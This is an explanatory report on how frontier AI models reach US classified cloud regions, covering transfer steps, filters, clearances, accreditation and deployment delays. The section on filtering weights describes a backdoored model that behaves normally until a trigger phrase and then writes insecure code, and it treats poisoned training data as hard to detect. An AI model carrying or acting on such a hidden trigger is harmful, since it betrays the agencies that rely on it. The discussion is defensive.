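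DISA started using Amazon's service in 2025. It runs software factories, shared environments where military teams build and test programs, at both IL5 and IL6. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) reports that moving data between unclassified and classified systems had often meant burning CDs by hand. A terabyte of model weights would fill more than 1,400 CDs.

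Carrying drives by hand is still a normal way to move data. *Birds of a Feather* (Bachicha, 2022), a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, lists "sneakernet" alongside data diodes as a method of cross-domain transfer. This method works well for large files. Reading a terabyte from a portable drive at 500 megabytes a second would take about 33 minutes, plus time for transport and paperwork. Amazon's list also includes Snowball Edge, a rugged storage device that customers load and ship, as authorized at IL6. But *Document history*, in AWS's documentation for China, describes the device as closed to new customers, so it may not be a long-term option in the United States either.

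A drive can bring in malware, as has happened on isolated networks before, and someone can use it to carry secrets out. Adam gives reducing both risks as a reason to use a cross-domain solution. A drive needs no permanent link between the networks, however, so an operator who moves weights only a few times a year might prefer it to having another connection to defend.

### One model update, step by step

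Suppose a developer has improved a model that an agency already uses in a Secret region, and the new weights take up one terabyte. For ordinary programs, DISA's link between its software factories covers the middle steps of the sequence below. The other steps follow normal software practice, so the people who approve them will differ between agencies.

1. Build and sign, on the low side. The developer packages the weights with the serving software and the libraries it needs, then signs the package with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can later confirm who signed it. The developer's release managers approve this step, after the company's own quality and safety tests.
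2. Hash. A program computes a short fingerprint of each file, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one bit. The developer signs the list of hashes as well. This takes minutes and needs no separate approval.
3. Scan. The cloud provider or the agency puts the package in a staging area and checks it for malware and known software flaws. Security staff approve the result. The package may wait here while someone works out which of the scanner's findings matter.
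4. Transfer. The cross-domain solution applies its filters and sends the package up. The officials responsible for the networks on both sides must already have approved the route and its rules, and an authorized person may have to release each package.
5. Verify, on the high side. Staff compute the hashes again and check the signature, using a public key that they brought in earlier. If a file arrived damaged, the high side cannot request another copy through a diode, so someone has to contact the low side and start again.
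6. Stage. Operators copy the package to storage near the accelerators. In Amazon's Secret region they could use DataSync, a copying service that checks the integrity of the data and that AWS (2025) added to the region in May 2025. The service's operators approve this step. They also need spare accelerators, since the old version is still running, and this could be a long wait if the region has few.
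7. Test. Engineers give the model the same prompts as on the low side and compare the answers. The agency also tries it on its own classified tasks. The authorizing official, who accepts the security risk for the agency, decides whether the new version needs a fresh review.
8. Deploy. Operators send a small share of requests to the new version, then the rest, and keep the old weights in case they need to go back. The agency office that owns the service gives the final approval.

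Government approval, the last step, matters because new weights would almost certainly count as a material change under the June 2026 presidential memorandum.

The first transfer will probably be the slowest. A route set up for documents and small programs may not accept terabyte files or an unfamiliar format, and someone would then have to change its rules. AWS warns that even changing a cross-domain solution's rules without affecting the system's approval can be cumbersome. Later updates in the same format can reuse the rules, but they will still have to wait for testing and sign-off on the high side, where the staff need clearances and probably have other work.

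### How long the transfer itself takes

The time to send a file over a network is its size in bits divided by the rate of the connection:

time = bits / rate

One terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second and about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

| Material | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
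| Kimi K3, as Hyperstack measured it | 1.56 terabytes | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |
| Ten trillion tokens of training text, about four bytes each | 40 terabytes | 3.7 days | 8.9 hours |

These figures assume that the connection always runs at full speed. A diode may send extra data so that the receiver can repair errors, and the filters may be slower than the fibre. If the whole chain ran at only 100 megabits per second, the terabyte would take about 22 hours. That is still much shorter than the months of laboratory testing for a new cross-domain product, and than most of the measured delays between public and classified releases of the same model, so transfer speed seldom holds up an update.

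Faster connections would therefore do little to keep a classified model current. Some updates are also much smaller than a full set of weights. An adapter, for example, is a small set of weights used alongside the originals to adjust a model's behaviour. An adapter one hundredth the size of the model would cross in 80 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, but it could change the model's behaviour substantially and would need many of the same tests.

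### What filters can learn from a weights file

Most cross-domain filters look for problems found in documents and programs, such as viruses, hidden attachments and paragraphs with classification markings. A weights file has almost nothing of this kind because it contains only a short header describing the layout, followed by the numbers.

Some older formats for model files can contain instructions that run when a program loads the file, so an attacker could use one to take over the server. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and a description of them. A filter can remove this risk by accepting only such formats and confirming that each file has the expected length and structure.

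The weight values are harder to check, because almost any number is a valid weight. An attacker with access to the developer's systems could train the model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then, for example, to write insecure code. The altered file would have the same size and format as the original, and no antivirus program has a signature for it.

Text searches of model weights may also raise false alarms. A given four-byte sequence appears about once in every 4.3 billion positions of random data, so a search for a four-letter codeword would find about 230 chance matches in a terabyte of random weights. Real weights are not quite random, but the problem would be similar.

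The filter may also reject the weights because of their size. In the example in Pulumi's documentation, it rejects archives that unpack to more than one gibibyte, and these weights are roughly a thousand times that size. An operator would have to raise the limit, split the file into many pieces or send it without an archive.

AWS says cross-domain solutions are designed to block anything suspicious or unrecognisable. They would block model weights unless someone wrote a rule to admit them, and that rule would have to rely mostly on the file's format and origin. Pulumi lists an "Opaque" transfer type for Microsoft's service without explanation. It is presumably meant for data that the filters cannot interpret.

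People can read training data, but they may not recognize a poisoned passage. It can be an ordinary piece of text whose harm comes from what a model learns from it, perhaps in combination with thousands of others. There is also too much text to read in full. Ten trillion tokens is roughly 7.5 trillion words, which would take one person about 57,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Human reviewers can therefore look only at samples and at whatever the software flags.

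Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection of such material an open research problem, and consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Their draft still requires operators to keep all outside data in a physically separate staging area until it has passed screening. This sensible precaution stops a careless download from going straight into the protected network, but it does not stop a poisoned file that the screening cannot recognise.

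The better protection for weights is probably to control where they come from. Staff on the high side can use a signature and a hash to confirm that their file is exactly the one the developer released. If the developer serves the same weights to the public, any hidden behaviour that outside researchers find in the public model can also be identified in the classified copy. But if an attacker altered the model before the developer signed it, the sabotaged file will still pass the check.

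### What stops working without the internet

Modern software depends on many outside servers. An engineer installing a serving program on an ordinary computer types one command, and the computer fetches dozens of libraries from public package repositories. In a classified region that command fails, so the operator has to keep a copy of the repository inside, and a single missing library can mean another trip through scanning and transfer. Amazon's container registry, which stores packaged programs, has IL6 authorization. The company's list does not show that authorization for CodeCommit, which stores source code, or CodePipeline, which automates releases, but does show it for related services that build and deploy programs.

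Isolation can also disrupt certificate checks. Computers use digital certificates to confirm that they are connected to the right server, and they may check with the certificate's issuer over the internet that it is still valid. If the issuer is unreachable, the software either refuses the connection or accepts a certificate that the issuer may have cancelled. A classified region therefore needs its own issuer and record of cancelled certificates. The same list shows no IL6 authorization for Amazon's two certificate services or its code-signing service. Customers can run their own software for these jobs, but they must maintain it.

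Commercial programs may also contact a licence server and stop working if they get no response. Vendors can avoid this with an offline licence file or a licence server inside the region. AWS License Manager, which tracks a customer's software licences, is available at IL6.

The loss of telemetry affects the developer more than the customer. On the internet, a program can send its developer reports of crashes, slow responses and signs of misuse. In a classified region, those reports stay on the high side. To get the developer's help with a fault, cleared staff must reproduce it with unclassified data or have the logs reviewed and approved for release. Fixing a bug might take much longer than usual because the developer's engineers cannot see it.

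Some providers have already done part of this work for unclassified systems. DISA requires IL5 services to keep working for users on the military's unclassified network, NIPRNet, if the department cuts that network off from the internet. A service that meets this rule has fewer outside dependencies to remove before it moves to IL6, but the provider would still have to move its management systems to SIPRNet.

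## Cleared staff and accreditation

Everyone with access to the systems in a Secret region must be a US citizen with a clearance, which takes a contractor about six and a half months to get on average. These requirements may constrain an AI lab more than the air gap does. A courier can bring in the model weights in a day, but some of the engineers who understand them may never qualify for access. The government also has to approve the region, and each agency has to approve what it runs there.

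### Who may work in a region

Citizenship comes first. At IL4 and IL5, DISA lets permanent residents work on the systems, but at IL6 only citizens may.

They also need a personnel clearance, the government's decision that someone is eligible to see information up to a certain level. IL6 staff need at least a Secret clearance, which is based on a Tier 3 investigation. Administrators whose misconduct could do damage across the whole government need a Tier 5 investigation, the kind used for Top Secret. The guide relaxes this slightly for "just-in-time" access, where an administrator gets special permissions only for a particular job. In that case, the supervisor needs a Tier 5 investigation, but the subordinate needs only Tier 3. Every IL6 provider must also have at least five people with Tier 5 investigations for higher-level meetings with the government.

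Under the 2009 executive order on classification, someone with a clearance may read classified information only if they also have a need to know, meaning that they require that specific information for authorized government work. An engineer who maintains an agency's servers normally has no need to know what the agency's analysts ask a model, even if the job makes it possible to find out.

The company needs a facility clearance, which despite its name is mostly a judgment about the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) grants it after looking at who owns, controls and manages the business. A lab with large foreign investors might have to limit their influence first. Some senior managers need clearances too. How many depends on the company's structure and the sponsoring contract, according to InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a compliance firm's guide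 to the June 2026 revision of DISA's rules.

People without a clearance, such as janitors and delivery drivers, can still enter the building with an escort. But according to InfusionPoints, an escort does not make up for a missing clearance when someone has electronic access. The revised rules count all of a provider's staff with system access as administrators, whatever their job titles. They also make Tier 3 the minimum at IL4 and IL5, so the classified regions will probably face more competition for the same cleared engineers.

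### What investigators look at, and how long they take

Anyone applying for a clearance needs a sponsor, which can be an agency or a company with a facility clearance. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses and jobs, relatives and contacts abroad, foreign travel, debts, drug use, arrests and mental health. Investigators compare the answers with criminal, credit and other records. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, and some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test. Officials called adjudicators then weigh the results against 13 published guidelines. Several of these concern ties to other countries, so a citizen with close family in China may find it harder to get a clearance than a colleague with none.

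The most useful figures for an AI company are the ones for contractors. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, published the averages that DCSA presented to an industry committee in 2026:

| First clearance for a contractor | Starting the case | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

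Other official figures look much better. For April to June 2026, the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of government vetting, gives 40 days for the group that includes Secret and 60 for the group that includes Top Secret. These figures cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The council calls investigation the longest phase, but for contractors adjudication now takes longer at both levels.

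Government-wide end-to-end times are also lower than the contractor figures, at least for Secret clearances. Jones found in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council first reported 104 days for a Secret clearance in late 2025, then published 92 days for the same quarter without mentioning the change. The council reported 205 days for Top Secret both times. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains that these averages include a very large number of military recruits, whose cases differ from those of contractors.

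None of these numbers is precise. *What DCSA Actually Does*, an article on a recruitment site, cites a December 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which found 86% of agencies' timeliness data inaccurate. GAO also describes a 2023 review by the intelligence community's inspector general, which found that several of the seven intelligence organizations it examined did not accurately record how long clearances took. These may include agencies that use the Top Secret regions, so a lab planning to work there has even less reliable information about clearance times.

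The wait for a clearance could get longer. DCSA's pending investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

A lab can avoid most of the delay by hiring people who already have clearances. Within the Defense Department, DCSA takes about two days to approve an already vetted worker's move to a new organization at the same or a lower level. Automated checks for new problems continue after that. ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert from these checks can stop an employee's move to a new contract, and that industry has no reliable timetable for resolving alerts.

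### The staffing problem for an AI lab

Many researchers at US AI labs are foreign nationals, and many of the citizens have never needed a clearance. A permanent resident who wrote much of a model's serving software could not administer it in a Secret region. The labs don't publish how many of their staff hold a clearance or could qualify for one, so the size of the shortage is hard to estimate.

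The number of people required is fairly small. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week:

168 hours ÷ 40 hours per person = 4.2 people

Keeping one position staffed around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. If faults can arise in the model, the serving software or the accelerators, and nobody understands all three, the lab needs about fifteen people for continuous cover. It could manage with fewer by keeping some on call at home, but they would have to travel to an approved site before they could work on a fault.

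The fifteen cleared staff also need the right expertise. A cleared systems administrator can restart a server or replace a failed accelerator. But if the model starts giving garbled answers only to very long documents, the engineer who wrote the relevant code can't see the logs, so the diagnosis depends on a cleared operator who may not know which details matter.

The lab could train cleared people to understand its model, or get clearances for the citizens who already do. Both would take months and draw experts away from other work. In *Another Supply Chain Vulnerability*, Schneier (2025) argues that the technology industry is so international that making anything with only US workers is hard and often infeasible. The classified regions show that it is possible for a cloud, at some cost, but no public evidence shows how well it works for a frontier model when something unusual breaks.

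### Microsoft's digital escorts

The best-known case of cleared staff relying on the expertise of people without clearances is Microsoft's unclassified Defense Department clouds. In 2025, ProPublica reported that engineers in China had helped maintain these systems for nearly a decade. The rules barred them from logging in, so Microsoft used US-based "digital escorts" with security clearances. An engineer described a job, such as updating a firewall or installing a bug fix, and the escort copied the engineer's commands into the cloud.

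This arrangement covered the most sensitive unclassified government information, including material that directly supports military operations. It did not involve Secret or Top Secret regions.

Many escorts could not judge what they were pasting. A former Microsoft engineer told ProPublica that an escort would have no idea if a script with an innocent name did something malicious, and one escort said "we really can't tell". Some escorts were former military personnel with little coding experience, in jobs that paid barely more than the minimum wage. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who said he helped develop the escort arrangement, replied that audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. Logs help investigators afterwards, but they would not stop a harmful command from running.

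Microsoft said that its staff and contractors followed US government requirements, that its global workers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that the escorts were specifically trained to protect sensitive data. It also said it had told the government about the programme. Former senior Pentagon officials said they had never heard of it. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the department, and it did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China.

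In July 2025, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers based in China for Defense Department clouds. It declined to tell ProPublica whether engineers in other foreign countries would replace them, or whether it would keep using escorts. The department changed its rules that September. ProPublica reports that escorts now had to be technically qualified in the system they were giving access to, and that companies had to log every command, along with the identities and countries of origin of the escort and the engineer. The department also excluded workers from adversarial countries.

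Congress put a version of the ban into law in December 2025. It covers indirect as well as direct access, which matters if a lab wants to ask its own engineers about a fault. Accounts differ on whom it covers. ProPublica first describes it as applying to people based in China and other adversarial countries, while GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes it as applying to citizens of those countries. If GovWin is right, a Chinese citizen at a lab in San Francisco might break the law by helping a cleared operator troubleshoot a Defense Department system, even by phone.

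A classified region could still have a milder form of the same problem. Its operators would all be cleared citizens, but they might be entering a lab engineer's commands without being able to evaluate them.

### How a Secret cloud gets approved

Accreditation is a government official's formal acceptance of the risk of running a system or facility for classified work. For a commercial Secret cloud outside military premises, the January 2025 version of DISA's rules sets out this sequence:

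1. A component of the Defense Department, such as the Army, sponsors the cloud service and applies on its behalf.
2. DCSA clears the company and the facilities that will house the service. This requires a contract with a DD Form 254, which sets out the contractor's classified work.
3. The provider builds the service to meet two sets of security controls. One is the High baseline of FedRAMP, the government-wide programme for approving cloud services. The other comes from CNSSI 1253, the rulebook for national security systems, and includes extra controls for classified information.
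4. An accredited outside assessor, which the provider hires, tests the service against these controls and writes a report.
5. DISA and DCSA jointly validate the report.
6. DISA's authorizing official grants a provisional authorization. This is the department's judgment that the service is secure enough to hold its Secret information.
7. Each organization that wants to use the cloud produces its own authorization to operate. Its authorizing official accepts the risk of putting that organization's information and software there.

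The department calls its own authorization provisional because of the last step. DISA can assess the cloud, but it doesn't know what every customer will do with it. The customer must also get separate approval to connect its system to SIPRNet, according to DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025).

A company new to classified work faces a circular problem. *239.7602-1 General*, a clause in the department's purchasing rules, generally lets officials award cloud contracts only to providers with a provisional authorization at the right level. But a provider can't get an IL6 authorization without a facility clearance, and it can't get the clearance without a contract. DISA acknowledges that a company without cleared facilities from other work can't get this authorization before it has a contract. The rules exempt private clouds in US government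 facilities, and the department's chief information officer can waive the requirement. A newcomer can also work with a company that already has the clearances, as CoreWeave is doing with Leidos.

To keep its authorization, the provider must run monthly vulnerability scans and have an assessor return every year. It must give 30 days' notice of any significant change, which DISA defines as one likely to affect the system's security. If it makes such a change without approval, it can lose the authorization. It must give six months' notice of a change in its ownership.

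### Above Secret

DISA's guide covers classifications only up to Secret and refers anyone who needs a higher level to the intelligence community's clouds. Systems that hold compartmented intelligence follow Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503). Under the directive, the head of each intelligence agency, or an official the head appoints, decides whether a system's risk is acceptable for its mission. Agencies should also accept one another's assessments where they can, so that each agency sharing a cloud doesn't have to assess it from scratch.

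Accreditation for the Top Secret regions resembles the process for Secret, since both rely on security controls and an official who accepts the remaining risk. Much less of the Top Secret process is public. There is no public catalogue of test results, and an outsider can't tell which conditions an agency attached to its approval.

Companies and some officials call Top Secret clouds "Impact Level 7" or IL7. The label is semi-official at best. DISA's levels are 2, 4, 5 and 6, and its guide has no IL7 requirements for a company to meet. A company that advertises a product as IL7 presumably means that it is approved for Top Secret work, but a buyer would need to ask which agency approved it and for what.

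A cloud can get Top Secret approval before IL6. Google's air-gapped cloud had approval for the department's Top Secret work more than a year before it had IL6.

### Which approvals a new model needs

"Accredited" can refer to a building, a cloud region, a service within it or one agency's application. DISA grants a provisional authorization to a particular cloud offering, not to a company or data centre. Putting a model in an accredited building therefore does not automatically make the model accredited.

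How much new approval a model needs depends mostly on how the agency gets it. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025) divides responsibility by type of cloud service. If an agency rents bare machines and installs an openly downloadable model, the provider is responsible for the hardware and the agency is responsible for everything above it, including the operating system and the serving software. The provider's authorization doesn't change, but the agency's own official has to approve the resulting system.

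A cloud provider that offers the model through a managed service must get that service approved. Adding the service counts as a significant change because it alters the scope of the region's authorization. The agency then has less to secure on its own, but it must still authorize its use of the service.

The lab could also run a finished product, such as a chat assistant, on another company's region. DISA would then treat the lab as a cloud provider. The product would inherit the region's approved controls but would need its own provisional authorization, which requires a sponsor, an assessor and cleared staff. Most labs would probably find it easier to let the cloud provider sell access to the model.

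| What needs approval | Who approves it for Secret work | Does a new model trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Building | DCSA for a contractor's site; another accrediting official if it is a SCIF | Only if the accelerators need a new or altered room |
| Region | DISA | Not usually, though new hardware could count as a significant change |
| New cloud service | DISA | Yes, if the model arrives as a new managed service or product |
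| Application | The agency that uses it | Yes, for the agency's first use |

It is less clear whether replacing one version of a model with another inside an approved service requires a new review, and two agencies could reasonably decide differently. DISA's rules depend on how a change affects security and don't treat AI models separately. A new version with the same file format and permissions might pass as a routine update. The case for a new review would be much stronger if the new version could also run code or search an agency's files.

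### What the assessors do not test

An assessor for a cloud authorization checks things like who can log in, whether the provider applies patches and how it encrypts stored data. These checks don't show how a model behaves. A model could invent facts, follow malicious instructions hidden in a document or write insecure code on a secret cue, and the service around it could still pass every test. The agency might look for these problems before it authorizes its own application, but the cloud authorization doesn't cover them.

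Congress has asked the Defense Department to fill part of this gap. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes a section of the December 2025 law that orders a new team to assess AI models. By June 2027, the team is to produce a department-wide framework with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements.

The assessors also rely heavily on what a provider tells them. Microsoft's security plan left out its foreign engineers, and DISA did not know about the escorts until ProPublica asked. An assessor can test whether a login system works as the plan describes, but it is much harder to find a group of people the plan doesn't mention.

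DISA's rules protect the government's data from the cloud provider and from other customers, but they don't require anyone to show that a developer's weights are safe from the provider or from the agency using them. For a lab, this is the most important omission. A service could meet all the requirements while a dozen of the provider's administrators had permission to copy the weights file.

The approval still gives a lab some protection. The administrators are cleared citizens who must log in with SIPRNet hardware tokens. DISA also requires the agency to appoint specific people to manage its cloud account, give them no more access than they need and keep central logs. These measures should deter casual copying and make it easier to trace, but they don't help if the agency decides its own staff should have the file.

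A contract could deal with that, and it should also settle who owns the weights. Under DISA's rules, Defense Department data that the department's users place in a cloud belongs to the department unless the provider's contract sets different terms. It is unclear whether this rule would apply to a licensed model, so a lab would be wise to get its ownership in writing before an agency employee uploads the weights.

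## Which frontier models already run in classified regions

US agencies have been able to use large commercial models in Top Secret clouds since January 2025, when Amazon and Microsoft announced authorized services three days apart. The two companies have publicly named five OpenAI and Anthropic models in their classified clouds, and a sixth runs on a nuclear laboratory's supercomputer. All six were at or near the frontier when they came out. Much less is public about how many people use these models or how many chips they run on.

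### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

Microsoft announced on May 7, 2024 that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud. The work took about 18 months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers* (2024), so it must have started around November 2022, about four months before GPT-4's public release. Much of the effort probably went into hardware and serving software that later models could reuse.

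The government still had to accredit the service before anyone could use it for real work. DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use in top secret* (2024) reports that William Chappell, a Microsoft chief technology officer, declined to predict when that would happen. Approval took another 254 days. On January 16, 2025, Microsoft announced that 26 more of its products had authorization for Top Secret work, according to DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use in Microsoft’s Azure*. They included Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models and which by then offered the newer GPT-4o. DISA authorized the service for Secret work in early February, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025).

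The early reports conflict on whether users could train GPT-4 further. Nextgov/FCW wrote that users could not train the model on new data because it was air-gapped, but Chappell told DefenseScoop that "they can fine tune it", meaning train it on their own material. An air gap alone would not prevent fine-tuning. Nextgov/FCW may have meant only that the model would not learn automatically from what people typed.

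Amazon offers models in its classified regions through Bedrock, a managed service with models from several developers. AWS launched Bedrock in the Top Secret cloud on January 13, 2025, with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (AWS, 2025). It added Bedrock to the Secret region on November 22, with Amazon's Nova Lite and Anthropic's Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, a government variant of a public model (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock is now available*, 2025).

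OpenAI also has a model deployed on government-owned hardware. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported on January 30 that OpenAI and Microsoft would put one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. The laboratory moved the machine to a classified network that year. By August 28 it was running o3, which OpenAI had not yet released when it made the deal. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the machine, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) lists the aging of plutonium among their subjects. Venado is not a cloud region, so it does not host other agencies as tenants the way a region does.

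Microsoft then made GPT-5.2 available in both its Secret and Top Secret clouds on January 15, 2026, according to the company's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026).

### How long the models took to arrive

The table counts the days from each model's public release to the announcement that it was on a classified system.

| Model | Classified system | Public release | Classified date | Delay |
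|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Microsoft Top Secret | March 14, 2023 | May 7, 2024 (not yet accredited) | 420 days |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Top Secret | May 13, 2024 | January 16, 2025 | 248 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Amazon Top Secret | October 22, 2024 | January 13, 2025 | 83 days |
| o3 | Venado, Los Alamos | April 16, 2025 | August 28, 2025 | 134 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, government variant | Amazon Secret | September 29, 2025 | November 22, 2025 | 54 days |
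| GPT-5.2 | Microsoft Secret and Top Secret | December 11, 2025 | January 15, 2026 | 35 days |

Google's Gemini is missing because Google Cloud lists "Gemini Pro" and "Gemini Flash" at IL6 without version numbers, so there is no release date to count from.

The delay has shrunk a lot, from 420 days for GPT-4 to 35 for GPT-5.2 on Microsoft's clouds. Those figures understate the change because the 420-day count stops before GPT-4 was accredited. Counting to the service's authorization in January 2025 would give 674 days. Much of the improvement probably comes from approving the service only once. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had to wait for the government to authorize Azure OpenAI Service itself, while GPT-5.2 went into a service that was already authorized.

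Six models is a small sample, though, and companies would be less likely to announce a deployment that failed or took two years.

A classified region that gets one model quickly can also fall behind on later ones. Sanfilippo's guide *Azure Government* (2024), last updated on August 9, 2026, still listed GPT-5.2, then almost eight months old, as the OpenAI model in Microsoft's classified clouds. A month later, three GPT-5.6 models reached Azure Government, the company's unclassified government cloud, but Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) does not mention the Secret or Top Secret clouds. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 likewise came to Amazon's unclassified GovCloud on September 1 (AWS, 2026). GPT-5.2 appears to be the newest model with a published date in a classified region, although providers may have installed later ones without announcing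 them.

No provider has published a breakdown of the remaining 35 days. Copying the weights takes hours, so most of the time presumably goes on packaging, security review, testing and finding free accelerators. Priority also affects the timing. Microsoft says demand from government customers sped up the release of GPT-5.2.

On February 9, 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI platform for unclassified work. The product went live 203 days later, on August 31, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, describes as months of security testing. That wait was nearly six times as long as GPT-5.2 took to get into Microsoft's classified clouds, even though ChatGPT didn't have to reach a classified network. The two cases are not quite alike, because ChatGPT was a new product on the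 platform and GPT-5.2 was one more model in an existing service. Still, the comparison suggests that approving and integrating something new takes longer than getting it across an air gap.

The delays in the table also leave out the time that each agency then needs to authorize its own application.

### Agreements and actual use

On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department's release covers both IL6 and "IL7", the semi-official label for Top Secret, but it describes planned deployments, saying the companies "will provide resources to deploy" there. In *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, DefenseScoop could not establish which of them already had full authorization, and the Pentagon did not answer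 its questions.

Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, described the group as a mix of open-source developers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS, so the eight agreements do not mean eight new models either.

The agreements followed a contract dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude. Until then, according to DefenseScoop, Anthropic was the only one of the original GenAI.mil partners whose models were also part of the department's classified work, through the software company Palantir. Michael later said the Pentagon had made a mistake by depending on a single model, whoever made it.

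The best evidence of current use comes from Michael's remarks to reporters in September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest was due to follow by the end of the month. Work on Maven, a military system built by Palantir, had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok, from SpaceX's xAI business, "way faster than both of them".

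Michael was on one side of a lawsuit with Anthropic, so the remarks are not a neutral assessment of the products, but they are good evidence that people were using ChatGPT and Grok. Michael did not specify the versions or whose cloud they ran in, so neither can go in the table. The remarks also covered only the military, so Claude may still serve other customers of Amazon's classified regions.

Public evidence shows that OpenAI has a contract to sell its models through Amazon's cloud, but not that they run in Amazon's classified regions. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Defense Department in late February 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI* noted that OpenAI's models were not yet on the Amazon cloud the government uses. In March, Reuters' *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (2026) reported a contract to sell them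 through Amazon for classified and unclassified work. OpenAI models have since appeared in GovCloud, which is separate from Amazon's Secret and Top Secret regions.

Gemini is approved for classified work, but there is little public evidence that agencies use it there. Google's air-gapped cloud has offered it for Secret and Top Secret work since 2025. However, Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips inside classified* relays a report by The Information in which an unnamed source said there was relatively little equipment inside the accredited boundary to run Gemini at scale. Google could therefore have listed Gemini for a year without agencies being able to use it much. Urwin (2026), in *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, describes a reported deal for classified use of Gemini from about the same time as the eight agreements.

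### Accelerators for serving

Venado is the only classified system here with a published accelerator count. Los Alamos built it with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips, each of which joins an ordinary processor to a GPU. If a trillion-parameter model needs 16 accelerators, as Kimi K2 does on Nvidia's H800, the machine could hold about 160 copies:

2,560 ÷ 16 = 160

The real number for o3 could be quite different, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's size and the laboratories also need the machine for scientific computing.

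Microsoft's *Unlocking New Possibilities* announced Nvidia H200 GPUs for both its Secret and Top Secret clouds, but as far as is publicly known, Microsoft has not said how many. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. That is enough for one terabyte of weights and leaves 128 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. A few users could share such a server comfortably, but many users with long documents would need more memory.

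Google's IL6 list includes GPU servers, again without types or numbers. The talks Tom's Hardware describes covered more GPU racks and the first use of TPUs, Google's own accelerators, in classified environments. Google runs most of its commercial Gemini service on TPUs, so until they arrive in those environments, it has to run Gemini there on GPUs, which it uses less for this purpose.

Amazon's announcements of Bedrock in the classified regions name no chips. AWS describes the service as serverless, meaning that customers send requests without renting or managing particular machines, so even customers may not know how many accelerators it uses. None of the four providers publishes how many requests its classified models handle or how long users wait. Outsiders can tell that serving works, but not whether a region could support a thousand heavy users or a hundred thousand.

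### What a model loses inside

Web search is the most obvious loss. A model in a classified region can't look up this morning's news or a software manual that changed last week. It has only what it learned in training and the documents the agency gives it. In the unclassified GovCloud, by contrast, AWS says Amazon has added web search to Kiro, its AI coding tool.

An agency can partly make up for this by importing news, manuals and reports and letting the model search the copies. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. Bedrock launched in the Top Secret cloud without Knowledge Bases, Amazon's ready-made tool for this, although customers could build their own. Intelligence analysts may find a search of classified reports more useful than a search of the web.

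Outside tools are harder to replace. A model acting as an agent on the internet can download a code library, query a public database and file a bug report, but inside a region each of those services needs a local equivalent. Bedrock's Agents feature was also missing at the Top Secret launch. In January 2026, Microsoft still listed better support for agents in its classified clouds as future work.

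Unclassified government systems also lag behind commercial ones, so isolation does not explain the whole gap. Microsoft's agent service did not reach its unclassified government cloud until September 2026. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, had no programming interface, no way to build agents and no access to email. An agency that moves from GenAI.mil to a classified region may therefore lose fewer features than a commercial customer would.

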